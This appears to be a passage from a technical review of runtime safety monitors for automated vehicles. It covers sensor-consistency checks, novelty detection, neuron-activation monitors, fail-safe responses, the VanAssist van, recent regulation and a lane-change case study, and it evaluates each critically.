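*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes the earlier version of the function monitor. The monitor checks that at least two sensor sources consistently detect the objects in a region around the car, which it can do without knowing which objects are actually there. One model uses a camera and the other uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Each produces a list of objects with their class, width, height, distance, time of detection and confidence.

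The monitor then works as follows:

1. It calculates the region from the car's speed, steering angle and size, and discards all objects outside it.
2. If both lists are now empty, it returns "consistent".
3. It compares every camera object with every LiDAR object. Two objects match if the differences in their properties are below set thresholds.
4. If an object still has no match when a time limit expires, the monitor returns "inconsistent". The time limit allows for sensors that work at different rates.

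The paper attributes the thresholds to a hazard analysis in one place and to empirical tests in another, and it gives no values. Suppose a match requires the same class, a difference of at most 0.5 m in distance, and at most 0.3 m in width and height:

| Object on the road | Camera list | LiDAR list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian, 8.2 m away, 0.6 m wide, 1.7 m high | Pedestrian, 8.0 m away, 0.5 m wide, 1.6 m high | Match |
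| Box with a picture of a car on it | Truck, 12 m away | No classified object | No match |

A single unmatched object makes the verdict "inconsistent". The monitor cannot determine whether the camera model reported a truck that isn't there or the LiDAR model missed a real one.

The published matching procedure can also overlook a missed detection, because it lets one camera object match several LiDAR objects and the properties it lists do not include direction. Suppose two pedestrians of similar size stand 8 m ahead, one on the left and one on the right, and the camera model misses one of them. Both LiDAR detections can match the single camera detection, and the monitor returns "consistent". Comparing positions and allowing each object only one match would fix this. The object lists in the 2026 version include positions.

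Aslam and colleagues tested the 2024 monitor on a model car, one eighth of full size, standing still on a laboratory track. They arranged three scenes:

- The LiDAR model detected a wooden dummy outside the region and the camera model did not. The monitor returned "consistent", because it ignores objects outside the region.
- With the dummy inside the region and again detected only by the LiDAR model, the monitor returned "inconsistent".
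- Both models detected a traffic light inside the region, and the monitor returned "consistent".

The program gave the intended verdict in all three scenes, which shows that it applies its rule. The paper reports no error rates, and they could not be estimated from three arranged scenes.

### Voting among several models

The 2026 version allows more than two models. A majority of them must confirm each object in the region before the car uses it. If one model deviates too far from the others, a component called the voter excludes that model's output, and the car combines the rest.

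A disagreement between two models does not show which one is wrong. Adding a third allows a majority vote, but the majority can be wrong. If one model detects a pedestrian and the other two miss him, the voter excludes the only correct output. The monitor still raises an alarm, but the combined description of the road omits the pedestrian.

The 2019 survey by Cheng and colleagues lists simpler rules for combining the models' outputs. Accepting an object if any model reports it leads to fewer missed pedestrians but more braking for things that are not there. Requiring every model to report it has the opposite effect. A majority vote is a compromise, and a team could reasonably choose different rules for pedestrians and traffic signs.

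Aslam and colleagues tested the 2026 function monitor on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park, again with one camera model and one LiDAR model. They placed a box bearing a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, and the LiDAR model assigned it no vehicle class. When the box entered the monitored region, the monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible even though the camera model's classification was wrong, because the box was blocking the car's path.

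The majority vote remains untested because the tests used only two models, and a majority vote needs at least three. The paper gives no thresholds, false alarm rate or rate of missed errors. Its abstract describes the work as "extensive vehicle testing", but the tests covered only one staged scenario per monitor, all in one car park.

### When the models are wrong together

Suppose each of three models misses 1% of pedestrians. The function monitor raises no alarm if all three miss the same one. If their errors are independent, this happens for one pedestrian in a million (0.01³). But if half of each model's misses involve the same pedestrians, perhaps people in dark clothes at night, it happens for at least 5,000 in a million (0.5%).

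Models can easily share errors. If none of their training sets includes a person lying on the road, they may all fail to detect one. In the 2024 prototype, both models used the same detector design, YOLO Nano, and both took their distances from the LiDAR camera. A wrong distance from that sensor would appear in both lists, so the monitor would find no difference between them.

Using different kinds of sensor should help more than using different networks on similar images. Aslam and colleagues (2024) mention the 2016 crash in which neither a Tesla's driver nor its Autopilot recognised a white-sided lorry against a bright sky. A second camera model might well have missed it too, whereas LiDAR does not depend on contrast between an object and the sky. However, heavy fog can degrade both cameras and LiDAR.

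Neither evaluation measured how often the models fail together. A team could find out by running all its models on the same labelled recordings and counting the objects that every model gets wrong.

### Comparing perception between vehicles

Other vehicles can also serve as a reference, because they observe the same road from different positions. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose combining object lists from nearby cars and roadside sensors into a common environment model. The monitor then compares each car's list with this model. If three cars and a roadside camera cover a crossing, and all except one car report a cyclist, that car has probably missed the cyclist. Pedestrians and cyclists could also send their own locations from hand-held devices.

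Delay is a serious difficulty. An oncoming car at 100 km/h moves about 8 m in 0.3 seconds, so an old report of its position may look like a second vehicle. The monitor can predict where the car has moved, but a wrong prediction can cause a false alarm or hide a real error. Running the monitor on a roadside computer keeps it independent of the car being monitored, but limits it to the data that car transmits and makes it harder to deliver a verdict in time.

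The monitor also has to account for what each car can see, because a car whose view of the cyclist is blocked by a van has not made a perception error. If all the cars run the same perception software, they may make the same mistake even from different viewpoints. Roadside sensors from another supplier would be a more independent reference, as would a traffic light that transmits its own state. Aniculaesei and Elhajji's system confused lights for different lanes, and the traffic light's message could have exposed some of these errors if it identified the lane.

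Castelino and colleagues present a concept and report no results. They propose to test it by simulating traffic and inserting faults such as missed objects.

### Deciding whether an image is new

Comparing models does not show whether the current scene resembles the training data. Mauritz's quantitative monitor looked for an exact match among tested situations, but two camera images almost never have the same pixels. The 2026 anomaly monitor therefore uses methods such as autoencoders to measure how much an image differs from the training images.

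An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Developers train it only on known images, so it should rebuild those well and others badly. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* describes the usual decision rule, in which the monitor calculates the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images. It classifies the image as new if this error exceeds the 99th percentile of the errors on the training images.

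The Clausthal researchers tested this on handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on seven of the ten digits, leaving out 2, 3 and 5. They then tested three versions on 100 known digits, 100 digits of the omitted kinds and 100 letters:

| Method | Omitted digits missed | Letters missed | Known digits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder with a redesigned, narrower middle | 8 | 0 | 8 |
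| Same autoencoder, comparing classes instead of pixels | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The plain version missed most of the omitted digits, presumably because they consist of the same kinds of strokes as the known ones. *ARAE*, a paper on training autoencoders, explains more generally that an autoencoder can learn features so generic that it also rebuilds unfamiliar images well. The second version compresses each image into seven numbers, one for each known class. The third passes both the original and the rebuilt image to a classifier, and reports the image as new if the classifier assigns the two to different classes. It found every new image but also flagged a fifth of the known ones. The researchers chose the network's layout by experimenting on this task, so these figures may overstate its performance.

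Street scenes are much more complicated than digits, so Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023) chose a method called GANomaly for their tests on real driving images in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*. GANomaly compresses an image, rebuilds it, then compresses the rebuilt image and compares the two compressed versions, so it depends less on individual pixels. During training, a second network tries to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones, which pushes the first network to produce more realistic images.

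In the 2026 car park test, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the scene and the car made an emergency stop. After Aslam and colleagues retrained the system with the recording, the monitor no longer raised an alarm for that scene. This shows that retraining can remove an alarm, but a different person in a different posture would have been a better test. The paper does not report whether the car's ordinary driving software then stopped for the person. As with the function monitor, it also gives no error rates.

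### Comparing activity inside the network

An autoencoder examines the image separately from the perception network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) instead describes how to monitor the perception network's neurons, which are small calculating units arranged in layers. In the monitored layers, each neuron is either on (a positive value) or off (zero).

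After training, developers run the training images through the network again. For each class, they store the on-off patterns of one late layer, using only images that the network classified correctly. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern is not in the set for the predicted class. To reduce alarms, it can also accept patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. For example, if the stored pattern is 001, a tolerance of one neuron adds 101, 011 and 000.

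The tolerance has a large effect on the results. For handwritten digits, the published percentages imply that the network misclassified 119 images, if the validation set was the standard one of 10,000.

| Tolerance | Images flagged | Errors among them | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 neurons | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 neuron | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 neurons | 60 | 19 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at a tolerance of two, the monitor rarely raises an alarm and almost a third of its alarms correspond to real errors. But it misses 100 of the 119 errors, because their patterns are the same as or close to patterns from correctly classified training images. On stop signs, more than half of the alarms correspond to real errors at a tolerance of three. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images, so this result probably comes from six errors among 11 alarms.

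Later monitors store the range of values that each neuron takes instead of on-off patterns, according to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

The missed errors in the digit test illustrate a distinction that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. An input is *out of distribution* if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data. It is *out of model scope* if the network gets it wrong. With f(x) for the network's output and Ω(x) for the correct one, the scope of the network is:

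D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A novelty monitor would raise an unnecessary alarm if the network correctly recognised a pedestrian in a carnival costume that appears in no training image. It would also fail to raise an alarm if the network missed a pedestrian who looks much like those in the training images. Retraining the network changes D_f, so the monitor's error rates must be measured again for each new version, just as a new version of Mauritz's function needs a new record of tests.

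It is also hard to draw a line between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a network classified about 94% of ordinary images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80% when they doubled the images' brightness and to 38% when they quadrupled it. There is no obvious point at which the brightened images become unfamiliar.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. They tested 54 scenarios, combining three image collections, nine kinds of unfamiliar input for each collection, and two network designs. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that made no mistakes. In most scenarios where the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the images were blurred, pixelated, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

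They propose judging a monitor by the errors it catches and leaving misclassified training images out of its record. Leaving out these images slightly raised the average share of errors caught by one simple monitor, from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. Mauritz applies the same principle in allowing only passed tests into the tested-situation set.

Real novelty detectors are also far from perfect. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that many of them measure something other than novelty, such as the network's uncertainty or the distance between internal features. A network can be uncertain about a familiar image and confident about an unfamiliar one. They find that larger models and more data do not solve this problem.

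### How well novelty predicts errors

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), with Guérin among its authors, measures the difference for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. A novelty monitor checks each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied its pixels are). A second monitor checks whether values inside the network lie within the ranges recorded for correct detections. The figures are shares of all images:

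| Images | Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Novelty | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Ordinary | Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| Mild noise | Novelty | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| Mild noise | Internal values | 3.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |

On ordinary images, about 21% of the results the novelty monitor rejected were wrong. The network was wrong on 20% of all images, so rejecting images at random would have worked almost as well. With mild noise, the novelty monitor caught every error by rejecting nearly everything, including the 68% of images the network handled correctly. The monitor of internal values was more selective on ordinary images but missed most of the errors that noise caused.

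These two monitors and a check of the aircraft's position and attitude together caught about half of the errors on ordinary images. The combination also rejected correct results on 31% of all images, and the researchers consider the resulting availability too low for safety-critical use.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes another check on the network's internal values. The monitor discards the network's answer if the internal features on which that answer normally depends are absent. This could catch a confident answer to an ordinary-looking image in which the network has not detected the runway. The paper also calls such an image "out of model scope", but it uses the term more narrowly than Guérin and colleagues do, since a network can register the right features and still give a wrong answer.

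*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested whether novelty scores, which measure how unusual a network's internal values are, predict failures. The paper reports the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. This probability was 0.64 to 0.73 for a network that maps lanes, but only 0.50 and 0.53 for VAD, a network that plans the car's path from camera images. For VAD, a failure was a planned path that was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds, or that led to a collision the human driver's path avoided.

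Monitors trained on labelled failures did much better. One that used VAD's internal values reached 0.84, and another that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.90. Adding the internal values to these inputs brought no clear improvement, so having to treat the network as a black box may not make a monitor less accurate.

Such a monitor needs examples of failures for training, and may not recognise kinds of failure missing from those examples. It also depends on how failure is defined, since a path 2 m from the human driver's may be safe. When Advani and colleagues instead defined failure as a path that came within 1 m of another road user, the score fell to about 0.70. Even under the original definition, the better monitor missed many failures. VAD failed on 31% of all frames, and still failed on 17% of the frames left after the monitor rejected the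 riskiest fifth.

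## Responding when a monitor raises an alarm

An alarm changes how the vehicle drives only when another component acts on it. Aslam and colleagues call this component of the dependability cage the "fail-operational reaction". A *fail-operational* vehicle can keep driving safely after a fault, perhaps with reduced abilities, whereas a *fail-safe* one stops.

### How urgent an alarm is

If a car starts to pull out in front of a cyclist, the qualitative monitor detects an action that breaks a specific rule, and the response has to block or replace that action before it takes effect. An alarm about an untested situation is weaker evidence of danger. On the street with a van on each side, the car may be about to do the right thing, and hard braking could increase the danger.

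A forbidden action is usually more urgent than an untested situation. But a lane change after 0.9 seconds of indicating breaks the one-second rule and may endanger nobody, while a car on an untested slippery road may need to slow down long before it breaks any rule. Both verdicts are yes or no, so they don't measure how much harm could follow or how soon. The team has to decide that separately for each rule. For untested situations, it can use the car's speed and its distance from other road users as a rough guide.

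The response also needs its own safety analysis. On Ariane 5, the software detected the failed conversion, and the specified response destroyed the rocket.

### Four responses

| Response | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | A person can recognise things that the requirements omit | Takes seconds, and the person may lack a clear view of the scene |
| Restrict speed | Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and the car keeps moving | Does not correct a wrong plan, and a slow car can obstruct fast traffic |
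| Switch to a simpler controller | Engineers can verify it more thoroughly, and the car may be able to finish its journey | Works only if the simpler controller can still recover |
| Stop | Needs little planning and no knowledge of what went wrong | The place where the car stops may be dangerous |

A team can combine these responses. When the car meets an untested situation with nobody nearby, it might be enough to record the scene and slow down. If a pedestrian is close or the alarm persists, the car could then stop.

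Aslam and colleagues arrange their responses in levels. At the first level, the voter excludes a perception model that disagrees with the others. When the anomaly monitor finds an unfamiliar object, the car switches to a simpler perception program that uses no machine learning. It groups nearby LiDAR points into clusters and compares their size and shape with fixed rules, in which a rectangle represents a vehicle and a cylinder represents a pedestrian. If the problem is too serious for either measure, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. A remote operator can also change the car's settings, drive it from a distance or send someone to it.

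Unlike a neural network, the simpler program has no training data for an object to differ from. But its rules do not cover every case. A person lying on the ground, as in the car park test, does not look much like an upright cylinder. The program may still find the cluster of points, so the planner should avoid clusters that match no rule instead of ignoring them.

### Why stopping on a motorway can be dangerous

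Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the second 45 m behind the first. The first is automated and brakes at 8 m/s² because of a false alarm. It stops after 56 m. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², so she travels 45 m before braking and needs another 75 m to stop, 120 m in all. She has only 45 + 56 = 101 m, and hits the stationary car at about 15 m/s (54 km/h).

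If the automated car had braked at 3 m/s², it would have taken 150 m to stop and she would have had plenty of room. But it would still be standing in a traffic lane. Each driver coming up behind it needs the same 120 m to stop, so in fog or on a bend with only 100 m of visibility, some would hit it unless they could steer around it.

Stopping on the hard shoulder or beyond the next exit is safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to change lanes first. Changing lanes requires working perception and planning, and either may have caused the alarm. A team therefore needs at least two kinds of stop, one that takes the car out of traffic and a simpler one within the lane for when the car can no longer detect its surroundings reliably.

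### Switching while recovery is still possible

Lui Sha's *Simplex architecture* is a well-known design for switching to a simpler controller. As Aniculaesei and colleagues summarise it, the system has a high-performance controller and a high-assurance controller, each able to do the task alone. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the high-assurance controller when the system approaches an unsafe state.

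The high-performance controller might be a neural network that drives smoothly but is hard to verify. Engineers can use it without proving that it is always right, provided they show that the assured controller can keep the car safe when it takes over in any of a certain set of states, and that control switches to it before the car leaves that set. The qualitative monitor instead rejects an action for breaking a rule, even when recovery would be easy.

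The decision module has to look ahead because the car keeps moving during the switch. Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a naval aviation design in which a monitor receives the aircraft's current state and a projection of its future state. If the aircraft is going to leave the limits cleared for autonomous flight, the monitor switches the aircraft's guidance to deterministic behaviour. They also describe Certified Control as a variation on Simplex in which the main controller has to supply a certificate, which is evidence that its proposed action is safe. If the evidence is inadequate, the monitor blocks or replaces the action.

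For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple switching rule is to hand over control as soon as

*d* ≤ *vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*) + *m*

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the car's speed, *τ* the total delay before the brakes take effect, *b* the deceleration that the assured controller can rely on, and *m* a safety margin.

### A timing budget

In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards the end of a stationary queue, and its assured controller can brake at 6 m/s².

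| Step | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Perception software reports the queue | 0.15 s | 4.5 m |
| The monitor runs its check | 0.05 s | 1.5 m |
| Further readings confirm the result | 0.20 s | 6 m |
| The assured controller takes over | 0.10 s | 3 m |
| The brakes build up pressure | 0.30 s | 9 m |
| *Total delay* | *0.80 s* | *24 m* |
| Braking from 30 m/s to a stop | 5.0 s | 75 m |

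The car needs 99 m, plus the margin. If the team forgot the delay and set the switch at the braking distance of 75 m, the car would have 51 m left when the brakes took effect. It would hit the queue at √(30² − 2 × 6 × 51) ≈ 17 m/s, or 61 km/h.

Even 99 m may be too short. If the faulty controller accelerates at 2 m/s² during the half second before the switch, the car needs about 105 m. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, it can brake at only 2.9 m/s² and needs about 177 m. The assured controller also relies on assumptions, so an alarm about an untested road surface should move the switching point too.

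The third step is the easiest to change. Waiting for more readings prevents some false alarms, but the car travels another 3 m for each extra tenth of a second. If a remote operator needed five seconds to understand the scene, the car would travel another 150 m. People are therefore too slow to be part of this sequence, but they can decide what happens after the car has slowed or stopped.

The team also has to decide when to switch back. If the main controller regains control as soon as the distance rises above the limit, the car may alternate between the two controllers. Requiring a larger distance before switching back would prevent this, as would leaving the decision to a person.

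### The VanAssist delivery vehicle

Between 2018 and 2021, four German universities and four companies developed an automated parcel van in the VanAssist project. A postman delivers parcels on foot while the van drives to the next meeting point, where he collects more. The Clausthal team's dependability cage had no quantitative monitor.

The qualitative monitor checked two safety requirements. The van must not collide with static obstacles, and it may operate only while its camera images are valid.

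For the first requirement, the monitor uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a *clear zone* based on its braking path. A slightly larger *focus zone* adds a constant margin. Both grow with speed and bend with the steering. A detector then searches the LiDAR data for obstacles in either zone. For the second requirement, the monitor measures the sharpness of each camera image and classifies images below a threshold as invalid. This can reveal a covered or dirty lens, but a camera pointing in the wrong direction can still produce a sharp image.

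A component called mode control combines these results with requests from a remote safety driver and selects one of five driving modes:

| Mode | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous driving | The van drives without restrictions, with a larger safe zone | The van's driving system |
| Limited autonomous driving | The van drives with restrictions, such as a lower speed, and a smaller safe zone | The driving system and the safety driver together |
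| Remote manual driving | The safety driver drives from the control centre | The safety driver |
| In-place manual driving | A safety driver in the van drives | The safety driver |
| Emergency stop | The van brakes hard | The safety driver |

When the cage is switched on and the monitor finds a violation, the van makes an emergency stop. Only the safety driver can release the brake, by requesting another mode. The control centre shows the driver the LiDAR points, the two zones, the camera pictures and a map. One centre can supervise several vans and transfer control of a van to another centre.

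Limited autonomous driving is useful when the monitor stops a vehicle unnecessarily. In the project's main scenario, the road narrows, its edges fall within the safe zone and the van stops. The remote driver looks at the scene and selects the limited mode, and the van passes through slowly with a shorter safe zone. The shorter zone is reasonable because the van needs less distance to stop at low speed, but Aniculaesei and colleagues still describe this as a weakened safety criterion, which is why a person has to supervise.

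The researchers first tried the system on a small model car on an indoor track. They tested the control centre and two kinds of emergency stop. In one, an obstacle entered the safe zone, representing children who run into the street after a ball. The remote driver waited until the way was clear, then restarted the car. In the other, leaves blocked the front camera. The driver could not remove them remotely, so in the scenario the driver asks the postman to do it.

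They then tested parts of the scenario on a track in Braunschweig with PLUTO, a full-size electric vehicle with eight LiDAR sensors and four cameras. PLUTO drove towards a static obstacle at roughly 5 to 20 km/h, and the researchers adjusted the zones and the detector until the vehicle stopped at least 1 m short. They also filtered out stray LiDAR points, after which PLUTO completed several laps without an unnecessary stop. They tested the camera check by holding a cloth in front of the lens, and adjusted the settings for each camera and for outdoor light.

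These tests show that the parts work together at low speed. They provide little evidence about reliability, because the researchers tuned the system on the same kind of test that they report and gave no error rates. They never ran the full scenario on the track. Children running into the street are moving obstacles, but the first requirement covers only static ones, and the researchers left moving obstacles to a later evaluation. The filter also sometimes failed to separate the ground from real objects. Aniculaesei and colleagues acknowledge that stopping in front of an obstacle is only a fail-safe reaction. They hoped to extend the system so that the van could steer around the obstacle and continue, as a human driver would.

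### When alarms are too frequent

VanAssist's operators must handle every emergency stop, so a service like this is practical only if few stops are unnecessary. Suppose a company runs 100 vans for eight hours a day, each van raises one alarm an hour, and an operator takes three minutes to handle each alarm. That makes 800 alarms and 40 hours of work a day, enough for five full-time operators. If one alarm in 400 concerns a real danger, the five operators together see only two real dangers a day, and they will probably get used to releasing the brake without looking closely.

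If each van raised an alarm after every minute of driving, it would stand still three quarters of the time, and the company would need about 75 operators at once. A monitor that flags nearly everything either stops the system or leads people to ignore its alarms. The quantitative monitor is especially likely to do this because most of the situations on Mauritz's motorway drives were missing from the hand-made tests.

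One remedy is to record every untested situation but intervene only when there is some further sign of danger. Developers still get new test cases, and the car keeps driving. The monitor can also combine repeated alarms about the same scene into one. Filtering the sensor data helps too, as it did for PLUTO, but a filter that removes stray points can also remove a small real object. After each adjustment, the team has to check that real obstacles still trigger the alarm.

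### What rules and standards require

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 would set common rules for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. As of early December 2026, it is not in force. Countries have six months from the official notice of 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

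UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers would need an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system. They would also have to show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and to monitor and report its performance on the road. Session reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, describe the draft as relying more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

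The UN calls the safe state a "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the guidance accompanying the draft. According to the proposal, the draft determines when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how. Under the proposal, the vehicle is expected to end up stationary with its parking brake on. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking space. GlobalAutoRegs records that UN experts were still revising the guidance in September 2026.

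Under SAE's proposal *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a vehicle that has left its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules, whether or not the design includes a person who can take over. However, SAE's *ADS* (2026), another proposal from April, points out that the regulation neither defines an "unsafe stop location" nor requires manufacturers to report a stop in one. A car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could therefore count as having reached its safe state, and the manufacturer would not have to report the stop as a failure.

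A vehicle can respond to leaving its domain only if it detects that it has left. Detecting this is a narrower task than the quantitative monitor's, which also covers untested situations inside the domain. The street with a van on each side is one such situation, so an alarm there would not by itself mean that the car had to stop.

Other rules differ in detail. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notice. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. As GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, a Level 3 car whose user fails to take over must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so, which would help it leave motorway traffic. The European Union's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on its legal database EUR-Lex, combine performance requirements and tests with documents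 in which the manufacturer shows that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

International standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a function is inadequate even though nothing has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers try to reduce the number that are both unknown and hazardous. Aniculaesei and colleagues present monitoring of the operational design domain as one way to help meet this standard. They attribute such inadequacies to operation outside the domain. That explanation is too narrow, because a perception model can mistake a billboard for a car well inside the domain. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives broader guidance on designing and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

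### A restriction on a whole fleet

A regulator can also restrict every vehicle in a fleet at once. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles considered the first incident part of a pattern that earlier corrections had not fixed. On 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways under both the deployment and driverless-testing permits, as MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports.

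*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five US areas where it offered them. City rides continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel. In effect, the pause removed freeways from the driverless cars' operational design domain.

The public accounts give no details of the cars' internal monitors, so the incidents are not evidence that a monitor failed. The incidents do show how a fleet-wide limit differs from a response inside the car. The limit came six days after the Burlingame incident, too late to affect that drive, but it did not depend on any car detecting its own mistake. Potter reports that before driverless freeway rides can resume, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

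## Measuring a monitor on a lane-change assistant

Of the projects described so far, only Mauritz's 2019 case study measured both monitors on traffic not staged for a test. An industrial partner supplied a motorway pilot that included the lane-change assistant. The pilot came as a compiled program without source code, so the team could find faults but not correct them. The team also had no prototype car, so it replayed recordings of two earlier drives on German motorways.

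### Two verdicts on 24 tests

A project partner designed 24 simulated tests from the assistant's requirements. The tests lasted 14 minutes 48 seconds in total. The partner's engineers compared the car's behaviour in each test with what they expected. The monitor checked the requirements about 28 times a second and marked a test as failed if the car broke any of them at any moment.

The engineers failed two tests and the monitor failed eight, with none in common:

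| Tests | Engineers | Monitor | Reason for the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 10 | Pass | Fail | The car made real errors while changing lanes |
| 15, 16, 17 | Pass | Fail | The monitor had no data on where the off-ramp was |
| 18, 19 | Pass | Fail | The assistant treated unknown lane markings as absent, and the monitor treated them as forbidding a lane change |
| 13 | Fail | Pass | The car could not take up the off-centre starting position |
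| 23 | Fail | Pass | The car did not get through a convoy to its exit |
| The other 14 | Pass | Pass | |

The engineers and the monitor agreed on 14 of 24 tests, which is no better than chance. If one had marked two tests as failed at random and the other had marked eight, they would have agreed on about 15. The engineers judged whether the car did what the test was for, while the monitor checked whether it broke a rule, and these were largely separate questions.

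In tests 7, 8 and 10, the car broke at least one requirement for three to four seconds, about as long as a lane change takes. Mauritz counts these as real faults. The engineers presumably passed the tests because the car ended up in the expected lane. But the badly worded 0.4 m rule had earlier flagged every lane change, so an alarm that lasts a whole lane change is also a reason to check the rule.

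The ramp alarms were false, but tests 18 and 19 are harder to classify. The monitor's reading is the more cautious one, because a marking that the software cannot identify might be a solid line, but the requirements did not specify which reading was correct. Missing data also weakens the passes in tests 20, 21 and 22, which involved on-ramps that the monitor could not locate.

### How 24 tests became 77 situations

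Mauritz's method requires engineers to approve each test, but the team in the case study dropped this requirement. It used all 16 tests that the monitor had passed, including the two that the engineers had marked as failed.

Those two tests supplied 36 of the 166 stored entries. Removing duplicates between tests reduced the total to 77 distinct situations. If the car later got stuck beside a similar convoy, the monitors could report that the situation had been tested and the behaviour was permitted, even though the engineers had rejected that behaviour.

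The set was also incomplete, because the software wrote situations to files more slowly than they arrived and saved only 166 of the 195 it should have saved from these tests. When a lost situation occurs on the road, the monitor raises an alarm even though the car passed a test of it.

### Coverage in simulated and real traffic

The team let the assistant drive twice on each of two simulated motorway rings, with up to 20 vehicles nearby. The simulator gave each vehicle a random speed and acceleration. The team then replayed the two recordings. One was from the A2, a busy motorway with three lanes in each direction, and the other was from the A39, which has two lanes and moderate traffic. In the replays, the assistant's decisions did not affect the car's movement.

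In this table, "tested" is the coverage, the share of all recorded moments whose abstract situation was among the 77. "Incorrect" is the share in which the qualitative monitor found a broken rule.

| Drive | Length | Distinct situations | Tested | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ring 1, first run | 10 min 37 s | 567 | 14.92% | 0.01% |
| Simulated ring 1, second run | 10 min 30 s | 624 | 12.19% | 0.00% |
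| Simulated ring 2, first run | 10 min 48 s | 488 | 15.58% | 2.17% |
| Simulated ring 2, second run | 10 min 38 s | 518 | 16.74% | 0.63% |
| A2 | 5 min 53 s | 1,078 | 0.68% | 2.70% |
| A39 | 6 min 34 s | 974 | 1.57% | 1.98% |

Real traffic was much more varied. On the A2, a new situation came up about every third of a second, compared with a little over a second in the simulator. Mauritz attributes the especially low coverage on the A2 to its third lane, because the hand-made tests modelled two-lane roads. (Test 23, with its three-lane motorway, seems to be an exception.)

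Every incorrect moment fell in an untested situation, so the "forbidden but tested" case never occurred. It would have been hard to observe on the road drives, though, because only 2.4 seconds on the A2 and 6.2 seconds on the A39 were spent in tested situations. Moments a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so these 8.6 seconds may contain only a handful of independent observations. If there were five, seeing no errors would be consistent with an error rate of up to 45%, at 95% confidence.

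The simulated runs contain more driving in tested situations without a broken rule, about six minutes. But the same simulator produced both the traffic and the tests. Many of the situations that matched a test were probably simple scenes with few other vehicles, where the car has few rules to break.

### Comparing the monitor with a permanent alarm

*Coverage* describes the tests, not how useful the alarms are. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures of usefulness. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* applies a simplified form of them to runway detection. In that form, *safety gain* is the share of all inputs on which the monitor catches an error, *residual hazard* is the share on which it misses one, and *availability cost* is the share on which it rejects a correct result.

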